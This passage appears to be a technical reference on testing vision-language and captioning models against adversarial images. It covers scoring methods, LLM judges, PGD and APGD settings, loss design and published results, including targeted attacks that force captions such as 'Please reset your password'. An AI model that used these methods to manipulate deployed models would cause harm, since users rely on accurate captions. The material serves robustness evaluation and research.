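To allow for rewording, many researchers turn the output and the target into vectors with a text encoder and measure the cosine between them. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) averaged this score over five of CLIP's text encoders. They paired each photograph from the ImageNet dataset with a random COCO caption as the target, then made the adversarial images on CLIP and tested them on five other models.

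Against the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, their attack raised the average similarity between the model's captions and the targets by only 1.5 points out of 100, from 44.3 for the unaltered pictures to 45.8.

A tester also has to score the clean image's caption against the target, because the two may already overlap. In the skateboard example, the original caption had a BLEU-1 of 0.39 against the surfing target, so the attack added only 0.10 to reach the final 0.49. Precision and recall by position didn't change. The attack replaced one word, and the keyword count is the only measure in the table that shows its effect clearly.

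The clean score also differs between models, which makes raw similarities hard to compare. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of CLIP score, from 0 to 1, on 1,000 pictures with random targets. On clean pictures, BLIP-2's captions averaged 0.448 and those of LLaVA-NeXT, a much larger model, averaged 0.291. LLaVA-NeXT's longer answers may account for part of the gap. When an older attack, MF-ii, was used on LLaVA-NeXT, it reached the target on 15.6% of pictures and the answers averaged 0.392, which is lower than BLIP-2's score with no attack.

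Xie and colleagues raise another objection to similarity scores. If an attack raises the average score from 40% to 45%, the increase doesn't show whether the outputs moved towards the target in a way a person would recognise or just moved away from the original. The same increase could come from a few outputs that match the target perfectly or from a slight shift in all of them.

### A language model as judge

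Their alternative was to ask a language model, GPT-4, for a verdict on each picture. The judge receives three texts: the original caption, the target and the output of the attacked model. The prompt asks it to think step by step and then give one of three scores:

- 0 if the output is still similar to the original, so the attack failed
- 0.5 if the output is unrelated to the original but doesn't match the target either
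- 1 if the output is similar to the target

A judge of this kind can accept "A surfer catches a big wave" and reject the caption about the man on the horse. It also gives its reasons, so a tester can look up why it made each decision.

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring protocol taken from two 2025 attack papers. The attacked model captions both the adversarial picture and a separate target image, and a judge rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the similarity is above 0.3, and the paper reports both the success rate and the average similarity. The note under the prompt template instead refers to a "clean" and an adversarial prediction. "Clean" presumably refers to the target image, because if it meant the original picture, a high score would mean that the attack had failed.

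The threshold is low by the prompt's own standards. In the prompt, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "Related but not highly similar", and only texts about the same subject should score 0.5 or above. The judge must also ignore fine details, so "A man on a surfboard in the air" would very probably count as a success. The skateboard caption from before the attack might pass too, since it also has a man on a board.

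The average similarity shows how much the low threshold matters. Against GPT-4o, Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 67.7% and an average similarity of 0.28. Even if every failed attack scored 0, the successful ones can't have averaged more than about 0.42, by this reference's own calculation. A typical "success" was therefore a caption that shared a theme with the attacker's sentence but didn't closely match it.

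Success rate and average similarity can also rank attacks differently. In the same paper's tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, one version of an older attack, AnyAttack, had a success rate of 56% and an average similarity of 0.24, while one version of another older attack, M-Attack, had 52% and 0.28. The test used about 100 pictures, so the gap in success rates is only about four pictures and could easily be chance.

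Xie and colleagues introduced their judge because human evaluation is slow and laborious. But neither they nor Sun and colleagues report comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human raters, so it's unclear how often a person would agree. This matters most for weak attacks. If an attack really reaches the target on 2% of pictures and the judge wrongly accepts 3% of the rest, the reported rate would be about 5%, and more than half of the reported successes would be the judge's mistakes.

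Checking the judge takes little work. Two people can each sort a couple of hundred outputs without knowing which attack produced them, and the tester can then compare the judge's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other. Perfect agreement is unlikely, because people also disagree about captions.

Judges need a control as well. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 0% on clean pictures for every model they tested, but this offers limited reassurance because a judge that compares an unchanged caption with itself will nearly always find no change. A harder test is to shuffle the targets, so that the judge compares each attacked caption with another picture's target. Any success it then reports is either a coincidence or an error.

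### Three possible outcomes

After an attack, the model's caption for a picture is either intact, wrong but not the target, or the target. A targeted success rate counts only the third outcome as a success and treats the other two as the same failure. The following invented results for two models, with 100 attacked pictures each, show how much information this can leave out.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
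|---|---|---|
| Caption intact | 75 | 10 |
| Caption wrong, but not the target | 5 | 70 |
| Target reached | 20 | 20 |
| **Targeted success rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Captions spoiled in any way** | 25% | 90% |

An attacker who wants to spread one particular message does equally well against both models, but model B is far worse for someone who relies on the captions, because nine out of ten of its captions are now false.

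The average of the judge's scores in *Chain of Attack* reflects this difference, since model A would score 22.5% and model B 55%, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of harm. An attack that spoiled every caption but never reached its target would score 50%, the same as one that reached its target on half of the pictures and left the other captions intact.

Xie and colleagues also report a fooling rate, which counts every caption that the judge scored 0.5 or 1. The share of pictures that reached the target is twice the average score minus the fooling rate. For their attack on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the average score, reported as the "targeted" rate, is 14.5% and the fooling rate is 28.4%. By this reference's own calculation, only 0.6% of pictures reached the target. Nearly all of the 14.5% would come from half-points for captions that were wrong but did not match the target.

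This assumes that the reported targeted rate is the average, as the paper's definition indicates. The main results are consistent with this assumption. Such an average must be at least half the fooling rate, and the reported rate meets that bound in all 25 combinations of model and attack.

Wang and colleagues cite the same scheme and use the same two names, but they must have counted differently. One of their attacks on the UniDiffuser model had a fooling rate of 72.3% and a targeted rate of 18.0%. With half-points, the targeted rate would have been at least 36%. Their targeted rate therefore seems to count only pictures that reached the target, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate in *Chain of Attack*. Sun and colleagues use "attack success rate" differently in their untargeted captioning tests, for the share of the CIDEr score that the attack removed.

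Because Wang and colleagues keep the two rates apart, one can work out all three outcomes from their results. These are the figures for two older attacks on LLaVA-NeXT, with the first two columns calculated for this reference:

| Attack | Caption intact | Wrong, but not the target | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 39.7% | 49.7% | 10.6% |
| MF-ii | 50.1% | 34.3% | 15.6% |

MF-ii is better than Chain of Attack at producing the particular caption an attacker wants but worse at simply making captions wrong, so a ranking by either rate alone would be incomplete.

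Some captions don't fit into one state because they combine the original content with the target's. If the picture shows a bird and the target is about baseball, a caption like "A bird on a baseball field" is partly intact and partly the attacker's. Xie and colleagues found such mixtures when they added increasing amounts of random noise to their adversarial pictures and the captions drifted back towards the original. The tester should decide how to count mixtures before running the attack, because afterwards it's tempting to pick the rule that gives the better number.

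"Intact" can also mean either that a caption matches a reference description or that it describes the clean picture correctly. The judge in *Chain of Attack* compares the output with a machine-written description of the clean picture, which may be wrong. If it is, an attacked caption that repeats the mistake counts as intact, and one that corrects it may count as fooled. When a picture has human-written references, the tester can avoid this by giving the judge those instead.

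## Running an untargeted attack

In a white-box untargeted attack, the attacker makes the loss on a correct caption as large as the budget allows. Written out word by word, that loss is

−[log p(y₁ | x + δ) + log p(y₂ | x + δ, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x + δ, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term uses the earlier words from the correct caption, even where the model would have written something else. The attacker can therefore compute the sum and its gradient without generating a caption. The model generates a caption only at the end, when the tester scores the result.

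### Raising the loss step by step

The usual way to raise the loss in small steps is projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps that name even when, as here, it climbs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ))

where xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size and Π is a projection back into the budget. In practice, a step has four parts:

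1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
2. Keep only its sign, and move each value up or down by α.
3. Bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit.
4. Bring any value below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range.

Suppose the budget is 4/255, the step size is 1/255, and a colour value starts at 100 with a gradient that stays positive. Four steps take it to 104. The fifth would take it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104. A value that starts at 254 stops at 255, the maximum colour value.

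The attack can ignore the size of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change. A value with a weak effect on the loss can therefore move as far as one with a strong effect without using more of the budget. A step can overshoot and lower the loss, so the version of PGD in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) returns the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it isn't the last one.

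The step size is hard to choose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps. Extremely small steps avoid this but don't improve the final result. The paper's alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and reduces the step size when progress slows. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

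In a run of 500 steps, APGD checks its progress after 110, 205, 285, 350, 400, 435, 465 and 495 steps (calculated here from the published rule). At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After halving, it continues from the best picture so far.

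The tester has to choose only the number of steps. APGD spreads its checks over the planned run, so a 100-step attack differs from the first 100 steps of a 500-step attack, and getting both results requires running both attacks.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the standard loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers, but the average gain was small. The classifiers kept an average accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD on OpenFlamingo but started at ε instead of 2ε, because they found this made the attack stronger.

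### Which caption to push away from

Because a picture has many correct captions, the attacker has to pick one for the loss. Schlarmann and Hein used one human reference per picture, which is still common practice. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) also selects one reference per picture, translates it into the other languages it tests, and attacks 500 pictures per dataset with APGD.

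An attack can raise the loss while the caption stays true, because it can make the reference wording less likely without ruling out other correct captions. For the reference "Horses eating grass", suppose the model is most likely to start with "A" and gives "Horses" a probability of only 5% as the first word. If a perturbation cuts that to 0.001%, the loss rises by 8.5, but the model can still write "A herd of horses grazing in a field", as before. (The probabilities are invented.)

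In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) run an attack against each of an image's five reference captions, score the resulting captions with CIDEr, and start a final attack from the perturbation that lowers the score most. Attacking every reference helps because an attack on one may only steer the model away from that wording. The caption then still matches the other references and scores well, and an attack on another reference may lower the score more.

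They compared this with the single-reference attack on 200 COCO pictures. For OpenFlamingo with a robust encoder, at a budget of 2/255, the single-reference attack lowered the CIDEr score to 67.9 and the newer attack lowered it to 30.4. The attacks also differed in numerical precision and number of runs, so the extra references may explain only part of the gap. With the ordinary encoder, the scores were 5.7 and 1.3, so either attack ruined the captions. A poor choice of reference is therefore most misleading when the model has some resistance to attack.

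Xu and colleagues instead pushed the model away from the caption it generated for the clean picture. This requires no human captions, so an attacker can do it with any photograph. It also directly lowers the probability of the model's original output, so a large enough drop will change the caption. But the new caption may be just as true, like the model's second-ranked caption for the stop sign photograph, "A stop sign on the corner of a street". If the clean caption is wrong, the attack could even produce a correct one.

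If a tester has five references, attacking each in turn seems safest, though it takes up to five times as much compute as attacking one. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Schlarmann and colleagues compared attacking the references with attacking the clean caption on the same model, so it's unclear how much that choice matters.

An attacker can also avoid choosing a caption. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that moves the image encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the clean picture. The attack first adds a tiny amount of random noise, presumably because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original picture. On Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small vision-language model, this encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model could run for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. The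 encoder-only attack doesn't guarantee a false caption, because the language model may still describe the scene correctly from the altered output.

### The OpenFlamingo experiment

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked a nine-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo model on 1,000 pictures each from COCO and Flickr30k. They ran 500 APGD steps on each picture, the most their resources allowed. OpenFlamingo can caption a picture with no examples (zero-shot) or with four other captioned pictures as examples (four-shot). An attacker might control the example pictures too, so they tested the four-shot setting with and without attacking the examples. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

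| Dataset and budget | Zero-shot | Four-shot, examples left clean | Four-shot, examples also altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no attack | 84.01 | 94.56 | – |
| COCO, 1/255 | 9.59 | 11.30 | 11.09 |
| COCO, 4/255 | 1.69 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| Flickr30k, no attack | 59.57 | 64.63 | – |
| Flickr30k, 1/255 | 7.45 | 8.51 | 7.45 |
| Flickr30k, 4/255 | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.37 |

Clean examples gave the model almost no protection. They raised its COCO score by 10.55 points without an attack, but by only 1.71 points under attack at 1/255 (differences calculated for this reference). Altering the examples as well lowered the score by only another 0.21 points, so attacking just the picture to be captioned is almost as effective. At 4/255, the zero-shot and four-shot COCO scores were all below the average for shuffled captions.

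Schlarmann and Hein also weakened the finished perturbations by setting the smallest 40% of the pixel changes to zero. The zero-shot COCO score rose to 24.99 at 1/255 but only to 3.65 at 4/255, so the attack at the larger budget remained strong without those changes.

They don't report scores for random noise of the same size, but another of their tests gives a rough idea of its effect. On 100 COCO pictures, the CIDEr score was 73.88 after a single APGD step at 1/255. One step of size ε can move every colour value to its limit, so it uses about as much of the budget as a long attack does. Random noise doesn't follow the gradient and should do even less damage, so the low scores after hundreds of steps come from the search rather than the amount of noise.

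Later tests on LLaVA support the same conclusion. Schlarmann and colleagues' multi-stage attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's COCO score from 115.5 to 3.1 at 4/255. In 2026, Malik and colleagues still reported single 100-step APGD runs alongside a stronger ensemble.

### Attacking without gradients

An attacker who can only see the model's captions can't compute a gradient, but can try many perturbations and keep the ones that work. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing a limited number of pixels.

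To choose the pixels, they use the attention maps of a captioning model such as *Show, Attend and Tell*, which show how much weight each part of the picture gets for each word. They add up the maps over the whole caption, keep the half of the picture with the highest totals, and pick pixels from it. They then set the colours by differential evolution, a search that works with a population of candidates. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colour changes, and new ones come from combining three old ones:

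new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

The attacker sends the altered picture to the model, computes the BLEU score of the resulting caption, and keeps the new candidate if the score is lower than before. Li and colleagues used five rounds. They let colour values change by up to 50 on a 255-step scale, far more than in the attacks above, but altered only 500 pixels for *Show, Attend and Tell* and 1,000 for BLIP, a more recent transformer model.

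The attack needs no gradients, but it does need attention maps and a correct caption for computing the BLEU score. For BLIP, the maps can come from another model. An attack on *Show, Attend and Tell* that takes the maps from the attacked model isn't strictly black-box.

Li and colleagues also ran a version that picks the pixels at random. The table shows the results on COCO, with all scores out of 100.

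| Model and metric | Score before the attack | Fall under AICAttack | Fall with random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Show, Attend and Tell*, BLEU-2 | 50.4 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| *Show, Attend and Tell*, BLEU-4 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| BLIP, BLEU-2 | 48.9 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| BLIP, BLEU-4 | 26.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Attention clearly affected only BLIP's BLEU-2 score. BLIP kept about three quarters of its BLEU-4 score. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many of the reference's words appear in the caption, fell by less than one point. Many of its captions probably stayed largely correct.

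The random-pixel version tests the choice of location, but it doesn't show how much the search for colours contributes. Hundreds of strongly altered pixels might disturb a captioning model even without that search. Checking this would require changing the same number of pixels by random amounts within the same limit, and Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

They report that their search beats PGD, which lowered the BLEU-4 score of *Show, Attend and Tell* by 9.3 points. But their PGD could change only the attention region and ran for 30 steps. They also describe its loss as the fall in BLEU, which has no useful gradient because it counts matching words. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a gradient attack on the caption's probability would perform.

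Another result in the paper may mean the opposite of what Li and colleagues conclude. They retrained *Show, Attend and Tell* with adversarial pictures and report that the attack then lowered BLEU-1 by 56.7 points instead of 59.1, which they read as a gain in robustness. But their main test gives a fall of only 12.7 points, and the clean score of 71.824 minus 12.7 is exactly 59.124, the figure they print as the fall. The BLEU-2 figure fits the same pattern exactly, though the BLEU-4 figure is off by 0.4. The numbers are therefore probably the scores left after the attack. If so, retraining made the model slightly more vulnerable, since its score under attack went down from 59.1 to 56.7. (This is this reference's own arithmetic.)

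Two attacks from 2026 resemble AICAttack but are targeted. *CaptionFool* changes only 7 of the 577 patches that BLIP receives, but it uses gradients and forces a chosen caption. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* uses an evolutionary search to steer the outputs of the vision-language models Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2 towards target categories. Neither paper measures how an untargeted search of a few pixels would affect a newer model.

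### When a run goes wrong

If the captions stay accurate under attack, the model may be robust or the attack may have failed. Attacks often fail because they run for too few steps, in which case the score keeps falling as the tester adds more. In the test on 100 pictures, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score was 38.57 after 10 steps, 19.39 after 100 and 7.49 after 5,000, so a tester who stopped at 10 would have greatly overstated its robustness. Targeted attacks need even more steps. Comparisons between step counts should use the same pictures, because the score also depends on which pictures are tested. After 500 steps, it was 15.72 on these 100 pictures but 9.59 on the full 1,000.

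With plain PGD, the step size can also be too small for the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.1/255 move a colour value by at most 1/255, even if the budget ε is 4/255. The tester can spot this by checking whether the largest change in the finished perturbation reaches ε.

Sometimes the loss hardly changes from the start. Croce and Hein found a classifier so confident that its gradient was exactly zero for almost every colour value, because the computer had rounded tiny values to zero. Dividing the classifier's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to make PGD work. In captioning, zero gradients are more likely when the attacker pushes away from the model's own clean caption, since the model may give each word a probability close to 1. The attacker can check for this problem by counting the zeros in the gradient.

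If the loss rises steeply but the captions stay correct, the attack has probably suppressed only one wording, as in the "Horses" example. The tester should then try another reference. It helps to save both the caption and the loss at several points during the run, because a tester who sees only the loss could mistake its rise for success.

An attack can also succeed in memory but fail once the image is saved. APGD may set a colour value to 100.4, which an ordinary 8-bit image stores as 100. At a budget of 1/255, this rounding can remove a large part of the perturbation, so the tester should save and reload the image before scoring it.

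Pictures that the model captions wrongly before the attack also distort the results. For example, Schlarmann and Hein show the original caption "Banana for drink", which is hardly a usable description. If a tester counts every wrong caption after the attack as a success, such a picture counts even if the perturbation did nothing. In an average CIDEr score, it makes the attack look weaker, because a score that starts near zero can't fall much. The tester can easily find these pictures by scoring each original caption separately, then exclude them by a rule fixed before the attack and report how many there were.

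## Running a targeted attack for a whole caption

A targeted attack for a whole caption has to get every word of one sentence right, in order. Chen and colleagues named their 2017 method for this Show-and-Fool. It searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

c × loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and the loss falls as the model gets closer to writing the target caption. The objective penalizes large perturbations instead of capping their size, and the constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to that penalty. If c is too small, the picture hardly changes and the attack fails. Raising c makes the attack succeed more often but alters the picture more.

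The best c differs from picture to picture. Chen and colleagues start with c = 1, run 1,000 steps of Adam (a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes), and multiply c by 10 each time the attack fails. Once a value works, they try values between it and one that failed, to look for a smaller perturbation. They allow five rounds per picture. A round took about 38 seconds on their graphics card, so a full search takes around three minutes (this report's calculation).

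Colour values must also stay within this model's valid range of −1 to 1. PGD clips any value that leaves the range. Show-and-Fool instead writes each altered value as the hyperbolic tangent of a free variable and searches over that variable. A hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so every candidate is a valid picture.

### Two losses for the same sentence

The first loss is the negative log-probability of the target caption ŷ. Schlarmann and Hein also minimised this loss on OpenFlamingo. It is the same word-by-word sum as in the untargeted attack, but with the target in place of the correct caption, so the decoder receives the earlier words of the target at every position. The last "word" of the target is a symbol that ends the sentence.

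The second loss works with logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives to all the words in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The word with the highest logit therefore also has the highest probability. To get a word chosen, the attacker only needs its logit to beat every other, and any further gain is unnecessary. Writing ŷₜ for the target word at position t and zₜ(v) for the logit of word v there, the loss at that position is

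max{ −κ, (highest zₜ(v) among all words except ŷₜ) − zₜ(ŷₜ) }

and the total is the sum over positions. The margin κ is the lead at which the attack stops working on a word. (The original paper calls it ε, which here stands for the perturbation budget.)

Suppose the target word at one position is "surfboard", with a logit of 4.0, and the highest logit among the other words is 5.5, for "skateboard". The loss at this position is the difference, 1.5. Some steps later, "surfboard" has a logit of 6.0 and the highest other logit is 4.8, so the difference is −1.2. With a margin of 1, the loss can't go below −1, so its gradient is now zero. The remaining steps work on the target words that don't yet lead by the margin.

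The table compares the two losses for this word, pretending that the vocabulary contains only the target word and its rival. (The third row is a further invented step, and the log-probabilities are this reference's own arithmetic.)

| Target logit | Rival logit | Margin loss, κ = 1 | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| 6.0 | 4.8 | −1 | 0.26 |
| 9.0 | 4.8 | −1 | 0.01 |

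The log-probability loss keeps falling after the word has won, though by less and less.

In a targeted attack, the margin loss should have less of an advantage over the first loss than Chen and colleagues suggest. They recommend the margin loss for testing captioning models in general because softmax can flatten gradients. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1, and some defences push probabilities to those extremes. The margin loss has a slope of −1 until the word has its full lead. But the first loss uses the logarithm of p, so its slope is −(1 − p), which is also close to −1 when p is tiny and fades only as p approaches 1, when the word is already the most likely. The exception is when the program computes the logarithm from a probability that it has already rounded to zero.

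### When winning every position is enough

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, so it must produce the target caption if each target word is the most probable at its position in the attacker's calculation. At the first position, the decoder's only inputs are the picture and a start symbol, as in that calculation, so it outputs the first target word. That word is then its input for the second position, which again matches the attacker's calculation, so it outputs the second target word. The same holds at every later position, through the end symbol.

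This guarantee requires a negative loss at every position, not just a negative total. For example, losses of −1, −1 and 1.5 add up to −0.5, but the third word is wrong. The sum printed in the paper stops one position early and leaves out the end symbol, so a model could write the whole target and then continue with "in the ocean". A tester who writes their own version should include the end symbol.

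Beam search returns the most probable sentence it finds, so a target can win every position and still lose. In this invented example the target is "a man":

- As the first word, "a" has a probability of 0.6 and "two" has 0.2.
- After "a", "man" has 0.3 and no other word has more than 0.1.
- After "two", "dogs" has 0.95.

Greedy decoding produces "a man", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search with a width of two also keeps "two" as a first word, and it returns "two dogs", which has a probability of 0.19. A margin of 1 doesn't prevent this, because the target word already has a logit lead of about 1.1 at both positions, which makes it three times as probable as its nearest rival.

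The first loss offers a guarantee that covers both methods. If the whole target has a probability above 0.5, no other caption can be more probable. Its opening words are at least as probable as the whole sentence, so they stay at the top of the beam throughout. Getting the loss below log 2, or about 0.69, is therefore enough, provided the decoder compares plain probabilities without adjusting for length. (This bound is this reference's own derivation.)

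The tester should generate the caption with the same settings as the real system, because an image that produces the target caption at one beam size may fail at another. Beam size may vary even for one model. Vinyals and colleagues later cut their beam size from 20 to 3 because it gave better captions, and the code that Chen and colleagues released has beam size as an option.

### Is the normaliser constant?

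Chen and colleagues derive the margin loss by writing a caption's log-probability as the sum of its words' logits minus a "constant", which they then drop. In their 2019 paper on exact caption attacks, Xu and colleagues object that this term isn't constant. It is the logarithm of the softmax sum, which includes every word's logit, and these logits all change with the picture.

They are right, and the mistake can lead an attack to lower the target's probability. In a vocabulary of two words, let the target's logit again be 4.0 and its rival's 5.5. If a perturbation raises them to 6.0 and 8.5, the target's logit goes up by 2, but its probability drops from 18% to 8%. An attacker who maximised the sum of the target's logits would count this as progress.

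The objection affects only that bare sum of logits. The log-probability loss includes the normaliser. In the margin loss, the normaliser cancels because both words at a position share the same softmax sum, so the difference between their logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The derivation contains a false step, but both losses that Chen and colleagues tested are sound.

Xu and colleagues' second objection is that the margin loss compares the target with its rivals one word at a time, always given the target's own earlier words, and never compares whole sentences. This is sufficient for greedy decoding, as shown above. With beam search, however, a rival sentence that starts differently can outscore the target, and the margin loss doesn't account for such sentences.

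### The original result and the rerun

Chen and colleagues attacked the *Show and Tell* model on 1,000 COCO validation images. For each image, the target was the caption that the model had written for another, randomly chosen image, and the attack succeeded only if the model produced that caption exactly. With the margin loss, the attack succeeded on 95.8% of images, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.213 over the successes. With the log-probability loss, it succeeded on 95.4%, with a smaller mean norm of 1.858. The margin loss may have needed larger perturbations because it required each target word to lead by 1, whereas any lead is enough for an exact match.

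When the margin-loss attack failed, the model's five top-ranked captions still came close to the target, with an average BLEU-4 against it of 0.25 at c = 1 and 0.42 at c = 10. Raising c to 10,000 made the perturbations almost seven times as long but left BLEU-4 at 0.42, so the size penalty was no longer what prevented success on these images.

Xu and colleagues reran Show-and-Fool two years later and got much lower success rates. They attacked a public version of the same model and ran two of their own methods in the same test. The norms in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

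| Objective | Exact match | Recall by position | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, sum of target logits | 52.3% | 71.4% | 1.52 |
| Show-and-Fool, margin loss | 65.9% | 79.3% | 1.74 |
| Xu and colleagues, log-likelihood | 71.3% | 88.6% | 2.35 |
| Xu and colleagues, margin between whole captions | 50.0% | 72.2% | 4.79 |

The 52.3% result is weak evidence about the original attack because it comes from the flawed sum of logits, for which Chen and colleagues report no results. The relevant comparison is between 65.9% and 95.8%, and several differences in set-up could explain that gap.

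The most obvious difference is in the search for c. Xu and colleagues multiply the size penalty, instead of the loss, by their constant λ, so λ corresponds to 1/c. They fixed λ at 1 for every image, which is equivalent to c = 1, the starting value of the original search. In the original experiment, an image whose attack failed at c = 1 got further attempts with values of c up to 10,000.

They also set the margin to 10,000, the default in the released code, while the original experiment used 1. No word ever leads by that much, so the loss keeps falling as words that are already ahead extend their leads. If one word is ahead by 1.2 and another is behind by 1.5, a perturbation that adds 2 to the lead and 1 to the deficit lowers the total loss by 1, even though it moves the caption further from the target. With a margin of 1, the same change would raise the loss by 1.

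The targets may also have been harder. Xu and colleagues used five per image, 5,000 in all, and appear to have taken them from captions written by a copy of the model they had trained themselves. If so, the copy they attacked might never have written some of these sentences for any image. The original choice of targets was meant to avoid this problem.

The third row of the table is good evidence that the set-up matters more than the loss. When the target is a whole caption, the first method of Xu and colleagues has the same objective as the first Show-and-Fool loss: it maximises the log-probability minus a size penalty. That loss reached 95.4% in the original experiment but 71.3% here, though the optimiser settings may also differ. The training of the attacked model matters too, since the same method reached only 44.0% on the copy that Xu and colleagues trained, even with a weaker size penalty.

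The rerun's margin attack succeeded less often than the original and used larger perturbations, with a mean norm of 1.74 compared with about 1.11 for the original (2.213 before conversion to the rerun's scale). However, the original average covers only successful attacks, while Xu and colleagues average over all attempts.

### A success rate for every trade-off

The log-likelihood attack of Xu and colleagues was far more successful on *Show, Attend and Tell*, where it produced the exact caption for all but 37 of 5,000 targets (99.3%). They attribute the difference to how the two models receive the picture. *Show and Tell* receives it only once, so its influence on later words must pass through the decoder's memory, while *Show, Attend and Tell* receives it at every word. In support, they found that the share of correct words on *Show and Tell* fell from the first position to the seventh.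 The two models also had different image encoders in these tests, which could account for part of the difference.

The 99.3% belongs to one particular trade-off, λ = 0.1. They repeated the attack with five other values:

| λ (penalty on size) | Mean ℓ2 norm | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.64 | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.67 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 41.3% |
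| 100 | 0.27 | 1.2% |

With the same model, pictures and targets, the success rate can be almost anything from 1% to 100% depending on the perturbation size, so the rate is of little use for judging a model unless that size is also reported. The table also shows where larger perturbations stop helping much. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 makes the average perturbation two and a half times as large and raises the success rate by about five percentage points, but the next doubling in size adds only 0.3 points.

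At λ = 100, the attack almost never works, yet its recall by position is still 20%. Unrelated captions would probably score close to this, because most of these captions begin with "a" and have similar structures. Scoring the unaltered pictures' captions against the targets would test this.

A fixed budget avoids some of this ambiguity, because every image gets the same limit and the tester can plot success against ε. With a size penalty, the tester can plot a similar curve by calculating, for each perturbation size, the share of images on which the attack succeeded with a perturbation of that norm or smaller.

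### How many steps a target costs

Schlarmann and Hein also ran targeted attacks when they tested different step counts on 100 COCO pictures. The budget was again 1/255, and OpenFlamingo's prompt contained no example images. The table shows the targeted success rates beside the untargeted scores.

| APGD steps | CIDEr after the untargeted attack | Success of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
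| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Ten steps ruined many of the captions but never produced the target caption. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have concluded that the model mostly resists targeted attacks, but 5,000 steps produced the target on 83% of the pictures. Success was still rising at 5,000 steps, so 83% isn't an upper limit. With only 100 pictures, each rate is uncertain, by roughly ten points either way for the 56% (this reference's own estimate).

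A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because the model must produce every word of the target caption, while any of countless wrong captions would satisfy an untargeted attack. Exact matching also hides early progress, since an output with all but one of the target's words scores the same as the original caption. If success is 0% after 10 steps, the loss on the target shows whether the attack is making progress. A loss that is still falling means the attack needs more steps, while one that levelled off early suggests a problem with the step size, the starting point or the target itself.

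Targeted attacks at small budgets are also easier to disrupt. When Schlarmann and Hein set the smallest 40% of the pixel changes to zero, the targeted attack at 4/255 remained strong, but the one at 1/255 needed more of the perturbation left intact.

### Long targets, hard targets and impossible ones

The password and vaccination targets show how much the choice of sentence matters. Schlarmann and Hein ran 500 steps for each:

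| Setting and budget | "Please reset your password" | "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, 1/255 | 51.66% | 4.00% |
| Four clean examples, 1/255 | 53.20% | 4.3% |
| Four altered examples, 1/255 | 86.00% | 23.20% |
| No examples, 4/255 | 100% | 83.80% |
| Four clean examples, 4/255 | 100% | 89.3% |
| Four altered examples, 4/255 | 100% | 100% |

With a perturbation limit of 1/255, the model looks vulnerable or fairly robust depending on the target caption. At 4/255, most of that difference is gone. Altering the example images as well helps the targeted attack a lot, although it made almost no difference to the untargeted attack. The attacker can then change five images instead of one, which helps more with the targeted attack because it is harder.

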